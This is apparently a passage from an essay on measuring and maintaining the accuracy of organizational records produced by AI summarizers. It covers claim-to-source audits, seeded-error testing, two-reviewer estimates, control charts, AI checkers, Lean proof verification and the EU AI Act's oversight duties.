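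### Official records, privacy and deletion

Public agencies must by law keep certain records, and national archives advise them on which ones. AI note-takers complicate this because a single meeting may now produce a recording, a transcript and a summary. Under the US National Archives' general schedule for transitory and intermediary records, agencies may destroy a meeting recording once they have a full transcript or detailed minutes, unless they need the recording as evidence of a decision.

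That is reasonable when the person who wrote the minutes attended the meeting and can vouch for them. If an AI system wrote the minutes, the recording may be the only thing to check them against, so someone should compare the two before deleting the recording. An attendee's memory is a weaker check, because Sim, Eiger and Kohno found that a wrong summary can lead witnesses to misreport what they saw.

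Keeping every recording forever is also a poor solution. Text costs little to store, but a recording may capture an employee discussing an illness or complaining about a colleague. European data protection law limits how long organizations may keep personal data and, in some circumstances, gives people the right to have it erased, so a ledger that doesn't allow deletion could break that law.

The lists used to correct dependent texts can also help with deletion, because they show which summaries might repeat the erased details. After deleting a source, the organization can record the deletion date and the date somebody last checked the claim against the source. Nobody can repeat that check, but readers will know why the link no longer works. A short, signed decision note avoids much of this problem because it preserves the decision without the rest of the conversation.

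Some records an organization keeps have to stay confidential. A reader who can't open the record behind a summary can ask the claim's owner to check the summary against it.

### The work of checking, and archives nobody reads

Review probably takes the most work. In the earlier hidden-error calculation, the company produced 4,000 claims a month. At three minutes each, checking them all would take 200 hours, which is more than one person's full-time job. The essay suggests starting with claims that authorize an action, state a constraint or assign responsibility. If these are 5% of the total, checking them takes ten hours a month, and the company can leave the rest labeled as unreviewed.

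Keeping originals does little good if people can't find the relevant passage. Doctors had the medication logs and still signed notes that contradicted them. AI systems can also have too much raw material. Using Qwen3-Coder-Next, Wang and colleagues' agent succeeded on 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks when it retrieved one log at a time, 96.0% when it retrieved up to five, and 91.3% when it retrieved up to ten.

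The importer team still needs a summary, because few people will read 20 sets of minutes to find one decision. A link to the second paragraph of the decision note lets readers check that decision in less than a minute.

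## How to measure whether an organization still finds its errors

A link to the decision note helps only if somebody follows it and recognizes a mismatch. To find out whether that happens, an organization has to measure its detection rate and its error rate, which is the share of all its claims that are wrong.

Suppose sales and support each have 1,000 claims on file, and each found five errors last month. Their error logs show the same count, but sales had 10 wrong claims and found half of them, while support had 100 and found one in 20.

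The error rate indicates how far to trust a claim today, but a manager needs the detection rate to know whether anyone would notice if the records got worse. A department with one wrong claim in 1,000 and no working checks has good records for now, but its log would look the same after a software update that made the assistant much worse.

### Checking random claims against their sources

In a *claim-to-source audit*, an auditor picks claims at random and compares each with the source record that is supposed to support it. The auditor notes whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If nobody can find the source, the claim fails. Replacing these claims with easier ones will make the records look more reliable than they are.

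A random sample would consist mostly of claims that hardly matter. A company can avoid this by grouping claims by how much harm an error would do and checking a larger share of the claims where it would do the most. The table shows this for the company that produces 4,000 claims a month, assuming each check takes three minutes. The error counts are invented.

| Type of claim | Produced | Checked | Hours | Wrong among those checked | Estimated total wrong |
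|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizes an action, states a constraint or assigns responsibility | 200 | 200 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Everything else | 3,800 | 300 | 15 | 6 | 76 |

The estimated error rate is 84 in 4,000, or 2.1%. Dividing the 14 known errors by the 500 checks would give 2.8%, which is too high because the important claims are 40% of the checks but only 5% of the records. The estimate is rough, since six errors in 300 checks are compatible with about 30 to 160 wrong claims in the second group.

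This audit takes 25 hours a month, compared with 200 for checking everything. But three minutes per claim is realistic only if each claim has provenance fields that lead to the right passage. If auditors have to search for the source and each claim takes 20 minutes, the same 500 checks take 167 hours.

If an audit of $n$ random claims finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. This is because, if a share $p$ of all claims is wrong, the chance that all $n$ are correct is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 300 claims with no errors, the bound is 1%, so 38 of the 3,800 claims could still be wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* likewise warns surgeons against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

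The bound is a poor estimate of the error rate, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it in further calculations to be cautious can backfire. Suppose auditors find no errors in 30 claims from sales and none in 300 from support. The bounds are 10% and 1%, and a manager who treats them as error rates will send all the reviewers to sales, although the only known difference is that auditors checked fewer claims there. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the audit result with other evidence. If the last audit of support found six errors in 300 similar claims, a sensible estimate for this quarter is between zero and 2%.

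An audit can also pass false claims. The importer's FAQ agrees with the launch note it cites, so the auditor has to trace the claim back to the decision note. The claim that a service runs on port 8000 agrees with a genuine but outdated source record. In each audit, somebody should therefore check a few claims by making a new observation, such as querying the service or importing a very large file.

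To find omissions, an auditor has to start from the source records, because a fact missing from the working records leaves no claim there to sample. The auditor picks source records at random and checks whether the working records contain what their readers need. An auditor who started with the retry test log would notice that no page mentions very large files.

If the organization keeps old versions, an auditor can also estimate the detection rate by sampling claims as they stood three months ago, finding the wrong ones, and counting how many staff have since corrected. If staff have corrected two of 14, the detection rate over three months is about 14%, though with so few errors the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

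### Planting errors to see who finds them

A *seeded error* is a known error planted under controlled conditions to measure how often reviewers find errors. Seeding gives a quicker estimate of this detection rate than using real errors, because nobody has to search for them first.

Suppose a team plants 50 errors in a batch of draft summaries, for example by deleting a condition or changing a date. Reviewers find 30 of them and also 12 real errors. They caught 60% of the planted errors, so if the real ones were equally hard to find, about $12/0.6 = 20$ real errors existed and eight remain. Finding 30 of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate between about 45% and 74%, so the number of real errors could plausibly be from 16 to 27, even before accounting for chance in how many real errors the reviewers found.

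The main difficulty is knowing whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and airports have the most data on this. They use threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

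*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added an image to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew about the practice but not which bags had an added image. When they pressed the alarm button, they learned at once whether the item was planted.

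The airport also hired people to smuggle real prohibited items through security. In almost 1,200 of these covert tests, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than for planted images. So planted images are useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes, but they overstate how many real threats screeners catch.

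If reviewers find planted errors at a higher rate than real ones, the estimate of how many real errors remain will be too low. Suppose they find 79 real errors and 90% of the planted ones. Applying the 90% rate to real errors gives an estimated total of 88, of which reviewers missed nine. If they found only 79% of the real errors, there were 100 and they missed 21.

Some planted images are too easy to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third (34%) showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose things in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. A planted error in a summary can look just as artificial. The best models for planted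 errors are probably real errors from the organization's own log, although the log contains only errors that somebody found.

Scoring an individual fairly also takes many trials. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. In the periods when scores were below 90%, it took around 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. Reaching the 0.8 they recommend for decisions about individuals took an average of 214 images per screener over the whole study. Most companies couldn't plant that many errors for each reviewer, so they should score teams rather than individuals.

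### Tests that don't look like tests

Laboratories have long tested their staff with samples whose content the organizers know. In most of these proficiency tests, analysts know they are being tested and may take unusual care. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a laboratory may analyze a test sample several times and report the average, although it analyzes routine samples once. In a 1977 study of US forensic laboratories, false positives and false negatives were both more frequent on samples disguised as routine work.

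The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, plants disguised test cases among its analysts' real work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a quality division separate from the laboratory sections prepares these cases with invented names, real street addresses and the usual police packaging. Between 2015 and 2018, the division submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests. CSAFE, a forensic statistics center, reports that Houston aims to plant cases equal to 5% of each section's output from the previous year.

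*Blind testing in firearms* reports on 51 planted cases in which one section's examiners made 570 determinations, none of them unsatisfactory. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 6% for cases. For determinations it would be 0.5%, but that bound is too optimistic because several determinations from one case aren't independent. Examiners also answered "inconclusive" on 40.3% of the comparisons where the true answer was a definite match or non-match. A reviewer of AI summaries could get a similar clean record by marking every difficult claim "unclear", so an organization should report those answers separately.

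Planted errors also have to stay out of live records. An airport screener who finds a planted item must examine the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real one. Houston keeps its test donors out of the national DNA database by checking unknown profiles against an internal list that includes them. For fingerprints, it registers volunteers under false names in the local database only. It invents only property and nonviolent crimes, because its examiners search prints from those crimes locally.

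A company could plant errors in drafts that its search software doesn't index and that nobody can publish until software has removed the errors. An error planted in the live wiki could appear in the assistant's answers by the next morning. Someone outside the reviewing team would keep a list of the planted errors and confirm afterward that none remain, including in an AI agent's notes. Nobody should plant a false customer approval anywhere a salesperson might read it.

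### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same records separately can estimate how many errors both missed, without planting any. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, 15 is half of the total, so there are 30. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

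where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each found and $m$ is the number both found. Together the reviewers found $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ errors, which leaves about five that both missed.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If only eight errors were on both lists, it would be 37.5 errors in total, with about 10 missed.

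The formula assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Reviewers who share a model break this assumption. Suppose a set of records contains 60 errors, and both reviewers rely on an AI checker that can recognize only 20 of them. Each reviewer confirms 18 of those 20, with 16 in common. The estimate is $18 \times 18 / 16 \approx 20$, and they have found 20, so they will conclude that they missed almost nothing, when they actually missed 40. The estimate covers only errors the shared checker can recognize, and the reviewers agree closely because they miss the same errors.

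Even without AI, the reviewers' lists can overlap too much, making the estimate too low, because some errors are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard. If the reviewers specialize, with one checking numbers and the other names, their lists barely overlap and the estimate is far too high. The method works best if two people with similar tasks start from the source records, and at least one of them works without AI and doesn't see the other's list until both have finished.

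### Tracking the measurements over time

A single audit can't reveal a slow decline. Some warning signs are cheap to track between audits, though each can mislead.

One measure is the average time between an error and its discovery. This average leaves out errors nobody has found, so it can stay low while old errors accumulate. Including the errors that audits uncover, with the age of each, reduces this bias.

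Another measure is the share of errors that outsiders report. If customers used to find one in ten errors and now find four in ten, the company's own checks have probably weakened, though it may just have more customers. Outsiders exposed the errors in all five public cases described earlier, but an organization can calculate this share for itself because it can also count the errors it catches internally.

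Software can log how often readers of a summary open its source. A fall from 10% to 1% would be worth looking into, even though opening a page doesn't prove that anyone read it. If managers turn the figure into a target, people will open sources and close them without reading them.

Numbers like these fluctuate from month to month. The physicist Walter Shewhart developed control charts at Bell Labs in the 1920s to help factories separate ordinary fluctuation from a real change. For a share with a long-run average $\bar p$, measured on $n$ items each month, the limits are

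$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose reviewers normally find 60% of 50 seeded errors a month. The lower limit is about 39%, so a month in which they find 19 or fewer should trigger action. The company should decide in advance what that action is, so that the people responsible for a bad month don't decide afterward whether it counts. It might require a second review before publishing that team's AI summaries, double the size of the next audit, and rebuild the most important pages from source records.

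The chart catches a sharp drop in detection more quickly than a gradual decline. If detection slips to 50%, the chance of crossing the lower limit is only about 6% a month, so the alarm would take more than a year to trigger on average. Many factories add a rule that treats eight results in a row below the average as a signal. If detection were still 60%, the chance of such a run in any given eight months would be about 1 in 700.

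A rise above the upper limit needs investigating as well. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores on planted images rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images.

### AI systems as checkers

An AI system could compare all 4,000 claims with their sources every month, which no team of people will do. Evidence from 2026 suggests that its verdicts need checking too. In the study by Laban and colleagues, AI judges rated damaged documents too highly. The opposite mistake also occurs, since few of the suspicious references in computing-education papers were hallucinated.

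An unreliable checker can still be useful if the organization knows how unreliable it is. Let $s$ be the share of wrong claims it flags and $a$ the share of correct claims it flags. If it flags a share $f$ of all claims, the true error rate is

$$p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

An organization can estimate $s$ from seeded errors and $a$ from claims that people have already confirmed by hand. Suppose the checker flags 80% of wrong claims ($s$) and 5% of correct ones ($a$), and it flags 320 of the 4,000 claims, or 8%. The error rate is then $(0.08 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05) = 4\%$, or 160 wrong claims.

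People can review the 320 flagged claims in 16 hours. They will find about 128 errors and 192 false alarms, and 32 errors will remain among the 3,680 claims the checker passed. The review is worthwhile for finding errors, but the flag count is a less reliable measure of the error rate. If the checker flags 7% of correct claims instead of 5%, the same 320 flags imply an error rate of 1.4% instead of 4%.

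Somebody should also audit a random sample of the claims the checker passed. A team that looks only at flagged claims won't learn which kinds of error the checker can't recognize. The risk is greater if the checker is the same model that wrote the summaries, because it may misread a source the same way twice.

### What mathematicians can check by machine

Mathematics has a far stronger form of automated checking. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians write a proof in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. This appeals to mathematicians because they can't personally check every result they build on, and have tended to rely on authors they know and journals they trust (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Writing proofs in Lean used to take so much work that few bothered, but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI now makes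 it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

A computer checks the proof of a theorem as the code states it, so people still have to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. It looks right, but it is false because natural numbers in Lean include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any proof of it.

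Of 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's headline result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. But a reader who sees "checked in Lean" and looks no further will believe that the computer verified more than it did, much as a reader of the importer's FAQ may take a working link as proof of approval.

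Comparing the two statements can be hard work. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the blog, hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

Most claims in an organization can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Whether the team approved customer rollout depends on who had the authority to approve it and what they meant, and no program can derive that from axioms. Software can check a few claims almost as mechanically, by querying a service every night to confirm its port number, adding up a ledger or rerunning the retry tests. An organization that automates those checks will have more time for claims that need a person.

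### Protecting the people who object

All these measurements depend on people reporting what they find. In 1996, Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in eight hospital nursing units. She had expected the better-led teams to have fewer errors, but their recorded rates were higher. A second researcher, who didn't know these results, interviewed the staff and found that the units differed in how safe people felt talking about mistakes. The better-led units had probably been reporting more of their errors. Eight units are a small sample, and the true number of errors is unknown, so a low count in a team's log could mean either fewer errors or less reporting.

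Aviation has gone furthest in protecting people who report errors. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report in time. Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001. Its air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, an increase that surely reflects greater willingness to report and not just more mistakes.

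These examples are good evidence that protection increases reporting, but weaker evidence that it makes flying or hospitals safer, because somebody still has to act on the reports. An organization could apply the idea to AI errors by not punishing an employee who admits passing on a false summary. It could also let any reviewer put a page on hold without first proving it wrong, the kind of power Columbia's engineers lacked when they asked for pictures of the wing.

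People also need enough knowledge to object. Regular work without AI might preserve that knowledge. The closest evidence again comes from pilots. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

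For the importer team, this suggests practicing judgment more than routine tasks. Once a month, an engineer might answer ten questions about the importer from the source records alone, then compare the answers with the assistant's, which would also serve as a small audit. Nobody knows how often people need such practice, since the colonoscopy study measured a possible loss of skill but didn't test a remedy.

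### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some of this compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the AI Act's rules on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use the systems must monitor how they operate, report serious incidents, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

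None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

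An assistant that summarizes meetings about an importer would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's rules wouldn't cover most of the records discussed here. Even where the rules apply, they don't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. An overseer could be aware of automation bias and still miss most errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A company could meet every training requirement and still give its reviewers only three minutes to check a 40-page report.

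Article 14 contains one rule that resembles the two-reviewer method. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. If both look only at the system's own comparison of the faces, their agreement will add less assurance than the rule seems intended to provide.

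Organizations must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for tracing errors. KPMG's report on AI agents had been public for seven and a half months before the first known challenge to it.
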